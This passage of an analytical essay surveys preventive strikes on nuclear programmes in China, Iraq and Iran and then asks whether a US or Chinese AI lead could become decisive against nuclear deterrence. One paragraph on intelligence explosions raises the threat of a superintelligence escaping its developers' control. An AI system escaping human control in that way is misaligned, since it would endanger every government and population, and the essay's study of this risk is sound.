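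In September, Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's president, visited Washington and proposed commando raids on Chinese nuclear sites. Kennedy asked whether planes could carry 300 to 500 men as far as Baotou, deep inside China, without being shot down. The failed American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs two years earlier had made him wary of plans based on hope. In December the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing, but it needed so many flights that they suggested looking at a nuclear attack on the same sites.

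Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the first careful study of what difference a Chinese bomb would make, and concluded in 1963 that it would not make much. He reasoned that because the United States could strike China but not the reverse, Chinese leaders would want the bomb mainly to deter an attack on their own territory. Johnson expected China to gain some political influence in Asia, which Washington could offset by reassuring its allies. Robert Komer, who worked for Bundy, inferred that there would be "less incentive for us" to attack.

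In April 1964 Johnson completed a second study, on the attack itself. Destroying the sites would have benefits, such as removing an immediate reason for India to build its own bomb. But American intelligence might have missed some of the targets, and even a successful attack would delay China's program by perhaps four or five years. China would probably rebuild underground with better air defences. It might also retaliate against Taiwan or American bases in Asia.

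On 15 September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather let China test a bomb than take "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action", and the president agreed. They left open bombing China's nuclear sites if war broke out for another reason, and acting jointly with the Soviet Union. Ten days later the Soviet ambassador turned down national security adviser McGeorge Bundy's approach about joint action, as he had in May 1963. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

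An attack on China's nuclear program would have relied on bad information. In August, American analysts wrongly judged that China would not have a bomb ready until after the end of the year. They also expected the first bomb to use plutonium from a reactor they believed they had found at Baotou. It used uranium enriched at a plant in Lanzhou, which they had described as behind schedule. Destroying only the Baotou site would have left the Lanzhou plant intact.

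The Chinese case gives some support to the claim about fear, because American officials were most interested in attacking when they expected the worst and became less interested as their fear eased. But other things changed at the same time. Lyndon Johnson was running for election as the candidate of peace, and he did not want the conflict in Vietnam to become a war with China. Bundy read the reassuring analysis, thought it understated the problem, and stayed interested in using force. Burr and Richelson note that China did not become more aggressive towards its neighbours once it had the bomb.

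By 1969 the Soviet Union was worried about Chinese nuclear weapons. Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border that March, and in August Moscow threatened China's nuclear facilities. A Soviet diplomat asked an American official how the United States would react to a strike on them. Burr and Richelson leave open whether the Soviets intended to attack, while Fuhrmann counts this as a case in which a government seriously considered it. The Soviets may mainly have wanted to frighten China into negotiating. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport in September, and border talks followed.

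Before China had a bomb, the Soviet Union repeatedly turned down American approaches about acting together against China's nuclear program. By the time the Soviets were frightened enough to threaten an attack of their own, China could already retaliate with nuclear weapons, though only on a small scale.

### Osirak

France sold Iraq a research reactor, Osirak, in the 1970s. Israeli leaders believed that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for a bomb. They first asked France and the United States to stop the project, without success. According to USC Dornsife, Israel then tried sabotage, and in the spring of 1979 it bombed the reactor's core while the core was in a French port. The bombing did only limited damage. Iranian aircraft attacked the reactor site in September 1980, a few days after Iraq invaded Iran, and also did little harm. On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed the reactor,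 killing ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian.

Prime Minister Menachem Begin said afterwards that Saddam Hussein would have built several bombs and that the result would have been another Holocaust. Israel had good reason to fear Iraq, which had fought against it in 1948 and 1973. The danger from the reactor was less certain, since it was under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. The IAEA is the UN's nuclear watchdog.

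The strike's effect on Iraq's nuclear programme is still disputed. Its supporters credit it with keeping Iraq from having a bomb by the Gulf War of 1991. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer (2011) concludes in *Revisiting Osirak* that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also led it to start a secret weapons programme. Ten years later, despite great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. A policy brief based on this research, the Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, adds that Iraq had intended to use Osirak to learn skills it could later apply with a more suitable reactor, not to make plutonium for a bomb.

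The political scientist Dan Reiter had reached a similar view in 2004. In a summary that Duck of Minerva reproduces, he concluded that the raid had not substantially delayed the Iraqi programme and might have hastened it. Nobody can know how fast Iraq would have moved if Israel had not bombed the reactor, since Saddam Hussein's war with Iran gave him another reason to want a bomb. Israel also made some indirect gains, since France, previously Iraq's most important nuclear supplier, refused to help after the raid.

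Whatever the strike's long-term effect, Iraq learned from it to hide its nuclear facilities. During the 1991 war, American bombers failed to hit a number of them, partly because the United States did not know where they were or that they existed.

### Iran

Sabotage came before open attack in Iran as well. Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, made the centrifuges that enrich uranium at the Natanz plant spin at damaging speeds while the control system showed normal readings. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. It probably broke about 1,000 centrifuges, which Iran replaced before installing thousands more. Iran did not go to war over Stuxnet or over the covert attacks on its scientists that the Belfer Center's brief also mentions.

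Israel's bombing of Iranian nuclear sites, which began on 13 June 2025, was a preventive attack by the strict definition. The Arms Control Association's *Iran's Nuclear Program After the Strikes* reports that no American or Israeli intelligence from the preceding days suggested a significant change in Iran's thinking about building a weapon. When he announced the strikes, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu said only that Iran could produce a weapon within a year or within months. Inspectors had regular access to the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow, though hours before the bombing the IAEA had found Iran in breach of its obligations.

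CSIS's *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program* reports that Israel did great damage but had no bombs that could reach Fordow, which Iran had built inside a mountain. The United States joined the attack on 22 June. Seven B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired more than two dozen cruise missiles at Isfahan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

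People who assessed the strikes disagreed sharply, partly because they were measuring different things. President Trump said that the strikes had "obliterated" the programme. A classified early report by the Defense Intelligence Agency put the setback at "maybe a few months", according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program*. The strikes did very well if judged by the equipment they destroyed. The Institute for Science and International Security, an American think tank, concluded that they had knocked out nearly 22,000 centrifuges and left "no identifiable route" to weapon-grade uranium at the three sites, according to Iran International's *June strikes destroyed 22,000 Iranian centrifuges, think tank says* (2025).

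The attacks were much less successful at eliminating Iran's nuclear material. In October 2025, IAEA head Rafael Grossi said that most of Iran's enriched uranium had survived and was still at the damaged sites (Vilches Arguello, 2025, *UN Nuclear Watchdog Believes Iran's Enriched Uranium Survived War With Israel*). It included about 440 kilograms at 60 percent purity, close to the 90 percent needed for a bomb.

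A much longer war began on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran with the stated aim of stopping it from building a bomb. Grossi had attended talks between the United States and Iran in Geneva on 26 February, and the IAEA described the negotiations as "ongoing" the next day, according to PBS's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended*. Reuters' *War fails to cripple Iran nuclear programme* (2026) reports that after three months of fighting, the IAEA had made no major changes to its assessment of the programme.

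An Israeli diplomatic source was more positive in April, telling AFP that Iran was "no longer a threshold power as it once was" (Arab News, *Iran nuclear program 'set back' but not wiped out*, 2026). Five months into the war, Ynet reported IAEA estimates that Iran still had enough uranium enriched to 60 percent for up to ten bombs, if it enriched the material further (*Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*).

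All of these judgements rest on old information. The estimate of 440.9 kilograms dates from 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began, and the IAEA can no longer establish how much uranium there is or where it is (EconoTimes, *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified*, 2026). An unchanged assessment may therefore mean only that inspectors had no new information. By November 2026, Iran had kept them out of the bombed sites for about a year and a half. In the three months before the IAEA board met that month, they had inspected only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*, 2026).

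The most awkward gap in the IAEA's knowledge concerns a fourth enrichment plant, which Iran told the agency about on 12 June 2025. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but the bombing made that impossible. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) adds that the agency still does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material. The strikes destroyed most of what the attackers had located, but also ended the inspections from which they would have learned about the rest.

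### What the statistical studies found

Individual cases have too many causes to show how much fear mattered, so some researchers have looked for patterns across many cases. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected all the cases they could find between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, the nuclear facilities of a state that had no nuclear weapons. They argue that states do this when they feel highly threatened. They could not measure that feeling directly, so they used signs of it, such as earlier violent conflict between the two states, an authoritarian government in the target state, and conflicting foreign policies.

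The clearest published result is the estimated effect of past violent conflict on the likelihood of an attack, which is 2.845 on the model's scale, with a standard error of 1.006. If past conflict made no difference, an effect this large would occur by chance less than one time in a hundred. Another team obtained the same figure in 2020 from the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't show that the interpretation is correct.

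In a 2009 working paper with the same title, Fuhrmann and Kreps also reported that neither fear of military retaliation nor fear of international condemnation deterred attackers. States that felt threatened enough were willing to accept severe consequences. This seems to contradict the American files on China, in which retaliation comes up repeatedly. One explanation is that the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons. It therefore offers little evidence about whether a state would attack a rival that could retaliate with nuclear missiles, as China and the United States both could in a conflict over AI.

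In January 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012) applied their findings to Iran in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* and judged an attack less likely than the media often implied. Iran had never fought a direct war with Israel or the United States, and both of the peacetime strikes they had recorded since 1941, on Iraq and Syria, followed several wars between attacker and target. They also thought an attack would probably fail, because Iran had spread out its facilities, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild quickly.

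Israel and the United States attacked Iran anyway in 2025, thirteen years later. This counts only partly against the study, because Israel and Iran had by then developed the history of violence that was missing in 2012, having fired missiles directly at each other in April and October 2024. The study's doubts about whether an attack would work have held up fairly well, but they did not stop the attackers.

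The 2010 study measures hostility and provides no direct evidence about decline. Bell and Johnson (2015), in *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War*, tested the theory of preventive war more directly. The theory concerns changes in power that leaders expect, but earlier researchers had mostly used observed changes. Bell and Johnson built a statistical model to forecast states' power and used it to estimate each state's future chance of winning a war. Across pairs of states, they found that an expected rise in one state's chances made the other more likely to start a war against it.

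This is probably the best statistical evidence that expected decline leads to attack, and it closely fits the bargaining model and its commitment problem. But a forecast by researchers only stands in for what leaders believed, and would miss a mistaken belief such as the supposed missile gap. A pattern across ordinary wars also cannot settle what happens when both sides have nuclear weapons, because such pairs are rare and have fought very little.

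### Retaliation, chances of success and visibility

The table compares seven decisions about whether to attack a nuclear programme. It leaves out attacks during wars that had begun for other reasons.

| Decision | Outcome | Could the target hit back hard? | Would an attack probably work? | What could outsiders see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States on the Soviet Union, 1949–54 | Held back | Yes, in Western Europe | Doubtful | Very little |
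| United States on China, 1963–64 | Held back | Yes, at Taiwan and American bases | It would gain four or five years | Some sites, partly misidentified |
| Soviet Union on China, 1969 | Threatened, then held back | Yes, with a few nuclear weapons and a huge army | Uncertain | Nuclear tests |
| Israel on Iraq, 1981 | Attacked | Hardly, as it was fighting Iran | Yes, with one main target | A reactor under safeguards |
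| United States on North Korea, 1994 | Held back | Yes, at Seoul | Uncertain | Known plants, with gaps in the records |
| Israel on Syria, 2007 | Attacked | Only at great risk to itself | Yes, with one main target | A secret reactor |
| Israel and the United States on Iran, 2025 | Attacked | Yes, with missiles | In part | Main plants under inspection |

The target's ability to retaliate best distinguishes the cases where states attacked from those where they held back. In 1994 the American defence secretary, William Perry, was willing to risk war to stop North Korea's nuclear programme, but North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and the United States settled for a deal that froze the programme for a time. Iran is the exception, because it was attacked despite having a large missile force. But Israel had weakened Iran's allies and air defences in 2024, and may have expected to withstand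 retaliation. Iran did retaliate in 2025, and in the 2026 war its targets included commercial data centres.

Nuclear weapons make the difference much larger. The only strike on a nuclear-armed state's facilities that Fuhrmann lists came during the 1991 war, when Iraq fired Scud missiles at Dimona, the centre of Israel's programme, and missed. Some Americans called for attacks on the Soviet Union in the 1950s, the Soviets considered attacking China in 1969, and Libya looked for partners to bomb Dimona after the Osirak raid, but none of these attacks went ahead. These cases are few, and a state that expected its nuclear deterrent to become useless might behave differently, but they give little support to the idea that fear of decline overcomes fear of nuclear war.

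The chance of success matters too, though less consistently. Iraq and Syria had each concentrated their work at one main site, which a single raid could destroy, while China and Iran had several. But President George W. Bush refused when Israel asked him to bomb the Syrian reactor in 2007. He later wrote that the Air Force could have destroyed it easily, but that bombing a country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel, which bordered Syria, had fought it repeatedly and felt more threatened than the United States did, then bombed the reactor itself.

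Israel also did not attack Algeria, which may have wanted nuclear weapons and was one of the last Arab countries to consider normal relations with Israel. Fuhrmann thinks Israel held back partly because the two countries had never fought a major war. But even states that have fought each other do not always attack. India had fought several wars with Pakistan by the 1980s, when Prime Minister Indira Gandhi approved a raid on Pakistan's Kahuta enrichment plant and then called it off at the last minute. Fuhrmann reports that Indian officials were worried about international condemnation, although the 2009 working paper found that it did not generally deter attackers.

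Secrecy protects a programme because an attacker has to know where the targets are, but it can also provoke an attack by a state that suspects the worst. Debs and Monteiro explain how in a 2014 article, earlier circulated as *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*. In their theory, a state chooses whether to invest in becoming stronger. If everyone can see the choice, the state knows that a large and rapid build-up would provoke a preventive war, so it does not start building up and there is peace. If the investment may stay hidden, the state might try to finish before anyone notices, and rivals who know this may attack without clear evidence.

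The theory implies that the better preventive attacks work, the more likely they are to fall on countries that are not arming. Effective attacks discourage real programmes, but they also make it worthwhile to act on weaker suspicions. Suppose a rival's hidden programme would do a state 10 units of harm, while attacking would do the state 2 units of harm and always stop the programme. The state gains from attacking whenever it puts the chance of a hidden programme above 20 percent. Knowing this, the rival arms only about that often, since arming more would make an attack certain. If the state sometimes attacks without further evidence, about four in five of its attacks will hit a country that was not arming. If attacks succeed only half the time, the threshold rises to 40 percent and the proportion falls to three in five.

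The attacks on Osirak and Iran do not fit the simplest version of this theory, because they happened even though inspectors had access to the main sites. Israel could not tell what Iraq and Iran intended to do with their facilities, or whether they had others. Iran, for example, disclosed a secret enrichment plant near Qom only in 2009. Inspections of known facilities only partly reassure a frightened rival, because they do not reveal a government's intentions.

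Governments would find one another's AI programmes at least as hard to judge as nuclear ones. The nuclear cases suggest that the United States and China would be very reluctant to bomb each other's data centres on suspicion alone. Cyberattacks are cheaper and easier to deny, as Stuxnet was. If they also worked well, Debs and Monteiro's theory implies that many of them would hit projects that were never bids for dominance.

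## How long technological leads last, and whether an AI lead could be permanent

Governments that armed or attacked out of fear were often wrong about what a rival had. They can also be wrong about how long a rival's lead will last and what the rival can do with it. A state that led in AI would eclipse other states only if they could never catch up and it could turn its lead into power over them.

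### American leads since 1945

The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb for four years, from its first test in July 1945 to the first Soviet test in August 1949. Forecasts of how long it would last varied widely. In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, told the secretary of war that any country with good scientific and technical resources could catch up in three or four years, because physicists everywhere knew the basic science. General Groves thought the Soviet Union might need 20 years, partly because he believed the United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's good uranium ore. On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the Soviet test, a CIA memorandum still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

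Spies shortened the American lead in nuclear weapons. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the Nagasaki bomb, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was a copy of it. The historian David Holloway estimated in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without stolen secrets.

The nuclear monopoly gave the United States limited power over the Soviet Union even while it lasted. The United States had only 13 bombs in mid-1947 and about 50 a year later. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin that June. American officials debated preventive war mostly when the monopoly was ending or over, and decided against it.

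The lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter still. The device that the United States exploded in November 1952 weighed about 80 tons and was useless as a weapon. Nine months later the Soviet Union tested a much less powerful bomb that used some fusion and was light enough for an aircraft to carry. In November 1955 it dropped a true two-stage hydrogen bomb from a plane, six months before the United States first did so. Latecomers had the advantage of knowing that a hydrogen bomb could be built. China later needed less than three years to get from its first atomic bomb to its first hydrogen bomb, while the United States had needed more than seven.

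Other American leads lasted for decades.

| Technology | United States | Rival | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, first test | 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
| Two-stage hydrogen bomb, first test | 1952 | Soviet Union, 1955 | 3 years |
| Stealth combat aircraft, in service | 1983 | China, 2017 | 34 years |
| Long-range conventional cruise missiles, first use in war | 1991 | Russia, 2015 | Almost 25 years |

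The last row slightly overstates the length of the lead, since Russia had such missiles for some years before it fired any at Syria. But stealth and precision weapons clearly gave the United States a long advantage. They helped the United States defeat Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999 with very few losses, though it never tried to use them to disarm or conquer a nuclear-armed state.

### Why some leads outlast others

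The political scientists Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become so complex that copying them is far harder than it used to be. Before the First World War, a country with good shipyards and steelworks could copy a new kind of battleship, and Germany had its own dreadnoughts within a few years of Britain. A modern fighter has a huge number of parts that affect one another in unexpected ways. Much of the knowledge needed to make them work together lies in the experience of engineers and companies, which hackers cannot steal. China stole a good deal of data about American fighters, yet its first stealth aircraft flew with Russian engines because Chinese firms could not yet make good enough ones.

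Jeffrey Ding, another political scientist, doubts that being first matters so much. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he finds that the countries that gained economic power in past industrial revolutions did so less by inventing technologies than by spreading them through the whole economy. Germany led the world in chemistry before 1914, but the United States became the leading industrial power, helped by large numbers of ordinary mechanical engineers who put better machines into every kind of factory. In the 1980s many Americans feared that Japan would overtake them because it dominated consumer electronics and memory chips. Japan never did, and computers spread more widely through American industry than through Japanese industry.

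Ding and the Gillis disagree less than they seem to, because Ding is explaining economic power and the Gillis are explaining military power. A country can grow rich using technology invented elsewhere and still be unable to build a stealth fighter. Leading in fighter aircraft for 30 years also doesn't necessarily make a country's economy grow faster.

AI resembles both cases. A trained model is stored as files of weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so a thief who copies the files gets the working product and not just the blueprints. In that respect, a lead in models should be even more fragile than the nuclear monopoly was. The best AI chips are much more like fighter aircraft, because making them takes machinery and experience that few companies have. Weapons that use AI will also need sensors, engines and trained crews. If Ding is right, a few months' lead in building a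 model matters little compared with the years businesses and armies need to learn to use it well. AI might speed up its own adoption, as electricity could not, but building factories and training soldiers would still take time.

### How far apart the United States and China are

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Every model at the top of the index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by 7 months on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, for instance, came out in September 2025 with a score of about 145, which OpenAI's o3 had passed in April.

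More recent figures compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones. Since January 2026 the best open-weight models have been four months behind on average, according to Epoch AI. The strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so there is little sign that China has fallen further back. The two countries look closer still in Stanford University's annual AI Index, which put the difference in performance between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent, according to Caixin Global (2026), though a small difference in scores can take months to close. All these comparisons leave out models that companies have not released, including stronger ones at the leading American laboratories.

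The gap in computing power is much wider. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power by the end of 2025. That is the equivalent of 660,000 H100s, though the true figure could be anywhere from 290,000 to 1.6 million. (The H100 is a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and analysts use it as a unit of computing power.) Epoch AI notes that these estimates exclude the computers Chinese customers rent abroad, which American rules generally allow.

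China cannot easily make up the difference with domestic chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, to produce the equivalent of 880,000 Nvidia H100s in 2026, against 23 million for Nvidia. Huawei's latest chip has about half the processing power of an H100. Huawei is also short of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Even if it smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as China could make in 2028, its output would be only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind until at least 2030.

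The gap also shows in individual data centres. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capacity of one of China's largest, in Inner Mongolia, at 81,000 H100s. That is 7 percent of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest.

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Epoch AI, so sevenfold growth takes about two years and 26-fold growth takes three and a half. By this rough calculation, China is about two years behind in the computing power it has acquired and more than three years behind in what it can produce, but only months behind in the quality of its models. Chinese developers have kept up by using chips more efficiently and by learning from published research and from their competitors' models. The main uncertainty in any forecast of the gap is whether they can continue to do so.

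Part of the American lead in hardware also depends on export policy. CFR, an American think tank, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. American leaders could therefore give up much of their advantage in a single year by allowing such exports. That possibility may not reassure Chinese leaders, since they have no control over the decision.

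### Would the gap grow?

The usual argument for a permanent lead is that AI will speed up AI research, so whoever is ahead will pull further ahead. There is now some evidence for the first half. In May, METR (2026), an American organisation that evaluates AI systems, criticised an Anthropic risk report for missing the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, considered Anthropic's announcement that its staff were adding eight times as much code per day as in 2021–24. Writing code is only part of research, and the calculation assumes that the new code is as good as the old, but every economic model Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagreed.

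Results for released models look less dramatic. The top score on Epoch AI's index has risen steadily by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. The pace may have been faster in 2026. Open-weight models were 8 points and four months behind the best closed models, which suggests that the closed models had gained about 8 points in four months. This estimate is crude because closed models improve in jumps.

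Faster progress does not by itself make a lead permanent. If a developer's speed depends only on how good its AI already is, a country that is seven months behind will reach every level of capability seven months after the leader, however fast both are moving by then. The delay stays the same, but the gap in capability grows as progress speeds up. If capability rises 14 points a year, the gap is about 8 points, and at double that speed it is about 16. In an intelligence explosion, the gap could be as large as the difference between today's AI and superintelligence. Even so, the second country would go through the same explosion seven months later, unless something stopped it.

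A shortage of chips could stop a lagging country from catching up, or at least slow it down. Once AI systems do most of the research, the number of researchers a country has will depend largely on how many copies of its AI it can run. A country with a seventh of the leader's computing power would have roughly a seventh as many researchers, even if it had stolen the best model. China's disadvantage in hardware has set it back only a few months so far, but could set it back much further if research became automated. Diminishing returns would help the lagging country catch up, since the leader would run into the harder problems first.

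The leader could also make a temporary lead permanent by using its months ahead to hold the other country back, for instance by sabotaging its data centres. This is one reason the commitment problem is so hard to solve in AI. A promise not to dominate others would have to include a promise not to stop them from catching up.

### How big a lead would have to be

Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue in *Against racing to AGI* that a small lead may never be decisive, because AI may improve in many small steps, none of which is enough to let one state dominate another. A state with AI at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but have little power over one at level 29. People who want to race often imagine instead a threshold, where any state with AI above it can dominate any state with AI below it.

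The size of the lead depends on how quickly developers move from one level to the next. If each level takes two months, a seven-month lead amounts to three or four levels. To be 15 levels ahead, the leader would have to climb one about every two weeks, which is more than four times as fast, so doubling the speed would fall well short. Nobody knows how many levels a decisive advantage would take, and it could be fewer than 15. Still, the example shows why a government should not treat every acceleration as a sign of imminent eclipse.

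Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that a leader could protect its models well enough to get so far ahead. On a common scale of five security levels, AI companies are generally thought to be at level 2 or 3, and only level 5 would keep out a determined effort by a powerful state. Reaching level 4 or 5 would probably take much longer than a few months. A rival that cannot steal a model can still train its own on the answers the model gives to paying customers, a method called distillation. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) advises the United States to also prepare to steal or reverse engineer AGI technology if China develops it first.

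But stolen models would not provide the chips to run them, and distillation works only on models that a company lets outsiders use. A developer could avoid distillation entirely by keeping its best systems to itself, though it would lose the income from selling them. Security might also improve quickly if AI helps defenders more than hackers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that none of their points is conclusive.

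Their last argument is that a state has a decisive advantage only if it controls its AI, and the risk that nobody will control it grows as AI improves faster. An intelligence explosion is the most likely way to get an unbeatable lead, but it is also a likely way to lose control of the system that provides it. This makes it less likely that one state will dominate the rest, but it shouldn't reassure other governments, because they would have as much to fear from an American superintelligence that had escaped American control.

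### What an AI lead could do against nuclear weapons

In his chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon explains why even a large, permanent lead might not give a state power over a nuclear-armed rival. To escape the threat of retaliation, the leader would have to destroy the rival's nuclear forces in a single strike or build an almost perfect defence against them.

A disarming strike would have to find and destroy submarines at sea, road-mobile missile launchers, bombers in the air and weapons buried underground, all at about the same time. Thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as planned, and nobody could rehearse the attack under real conditions. AGI might be very good at analysing data from satellites and underwater sensors, but the rival could confuse it with cheap decoys, and it could not predict a choice that a commander made by flipping a coin in private.

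Suppose a state has 200 weapons in separate places and an attacker has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one. The chance of destroying them all is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13 percent. At 99.9 percent for each weapon, the chance rises to 82 percent, which still leaves almost one chance in five that at least one weapon survives to destroy a city. The attacker would also have to be sure that the 99.9 percent figure was correct, and Fearon doubts that any AGI could reliably estimate the odds for such a complicated and unprecedented attack.

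This calculation treats each weapon as a separate problem, but a cyberattack on the rival's command system might disable many weapons at once, since crews cannot fire without orders. Fearon replies that states already keep such systems largely disconnected from outside networks and could isolate them further. The damage would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before communications recovered. States can also plan for a loss of contact. British submarines carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the commander what to do if a nuclear attack has destroyed the government.

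A perfect defence would be harder still. The rival could overwhelm it with decoys or use missiles that change course unpredictably. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean, partly out of concern about American missile defences. As a last resort, the rival could smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities in advance. Fearon points out that governments have never managed to keep drugs out, and he thinks only something close to universal mind control could guarantee success against a determined enemy.

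If Fearon is right, economic and conventional military superiority count for much less than they used to, because a nuclear-armed state that is losing on the battlefield can raise the risk of nuclear war. Victory in a conflict between nuclear powers then depends largely on which side cares more about the outcome, and a government fighting for its survival cares a great deal.

### Replies to Fearon

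Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are more worried about nuclear forces. They think AI could make it much easier to find submarines and missiles, and that swarms of fast autonomous weapons might destroy launchers or command centres before anyone could respond. Fearon accepts that AGI could weaken nuclear forces as states operate them today. He expects states to adapt by hiding weapons better, building more of them or finding new ways to deliver them, though he admits such an arms race would be costly and dangerous.

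So the disagreement is largely about time. New submarines take years to build, and an intelligence explosion might give the leader new ways of finding the old ones within months. But a design for a perfect underwater sensor is no threat until factories have made thousands of sensors and ships have put them in the sea, and a rival would have a fair chance of noticing. The rival could also send more submarines to sea or move its launchers more often, which takes only days or weeks. Fearon's argument is therefore strongest for states with large and varied forces, such as Russia and the United States, and weaker for a state with a small arsenal in a few known places. China's arsenal is much smaller than the American one, though it is growing fast.

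Another objection is that a state can be eclipsed without being conquered. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons when it fell apart in 1991. They had protected it from invasion but could not save its economy, its alliances or its ruling party. A state far ahead in AI might outgrow its rivals, draw away their allies and turn their citizens against them, without giving them a good occasion to threaten nuclear war. Fearon thinks total control of public opinion is fanciful and expects AI propaganda to produce more distrust and division instead. He also grants that a state with better AI could take territory that a nuclear-armed opponent did not consider vital. If only one side could find every weakness in the other's military networks, its conventional forces might also become far more powerful, at least for a while.

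These concessions allow for a serious loss of power and influence, but not for the complete domination in Bostrom's definition of a decisive strategic advantage. A state that expects to become poorer and less influential has reason to invest, bargain and copy, but much less reason to risk nuclear war than one that expects its enemies to overthrow it. But an authoritarian government may not see much difference between losing influence and being removed from power, particularly if its leaders remember the fall of the Soviet Communist Party.

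### Whether latecomers could overtake

CNAS argues that building AGI would not automatically make a country dominant, because the country would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence. The AGI would have to do valuable jobs more cheaply than the alternatives, and sometimes a country might fail to turn it into these advantages at all.

RAND researcher Jackson (2026) goes further in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, suggesting that the first country to develop advanced AI could end up behind. The paper builds on Ding's distinction between a sprint to invent advanced AI and a marathon to benefit from it. The paper argues that AI will cause accidents, help criminals and put people out of work, and that a country's net gain is what remains after subtracting this harm. A country that handles these problems well could overtake one that got the technology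 sooner. It could also learn from the leader's mistakes, and if it had stayed out of the sprint, it would have no development debts to pay off.

Jackson illustrates the point with hypothetical scenarios in which the runner-up's costs are 5 percent lower than the winner's. How much this helps the runner-up depends on how large the costs are. The table shows how long the runner-up would take to overtake the winner in total gains if AI brought each country benefits worth 100 a year and the winner had it one year earlier.

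| Winner's yearly costs | Winner's yearly net gain | Runner-up's yearly net gain | Time until the runner-up is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 81 | 81 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | 21 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | A little over 3 years |

When AI does little harm, the runner-up needs a lifetime to make up for a single year's delay. It catches up quickly only if the damage cancels most of the benefit. If the damage to the winner rose to 104, the winner would have a net loss of 4 a year while the runner-up gained slightly, and coming second would be better from the start. Jackson's argument is therefore a good reason to invest in resilience, but it shows that latecomers will overtake the winner only if advanced AI is barely worth having.

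In such a world, the loser would do about as well as the winner, so the gap between A and B in RAND's racing model would be small, and a country would gain very little by rushing. But Jackson's scenarios assume that the runner-up eventually gets the technology and can use it freely, so they cannot reassure a government that expects the winner to use its head start to keep everyone else out.

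## Laboratory and survey experiments

Experimenters can create, on a small scale, the belief that a rival's lead will last by giving some participants more reason than others to expect it. Such experiments test most directly whether expected decline leads to attack, because researchers have turned the theory of preventive war into games that people play for money. The evidence on sabotage comes from simulated workplaces, and most of the evidence on acceleration comes from patent races and other contests, so both apply to governments only by analogy.

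### Attacking before growing weaker

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), the political scientist Dustin Tingley turned Fearon's model of the commitment problem into a game for 72 students. In each round, the rising player proposes how to divide a resource, and the declining player accepts or rejects the offer. If the declining player rejects it, each player loses a fifth of one round's resource, and a lottery decides who keeps the whole resource for the rest of the game. The declining player has a 70 percent chance of winning this lottery in the first round, but only 30 percent from the second round onwards.

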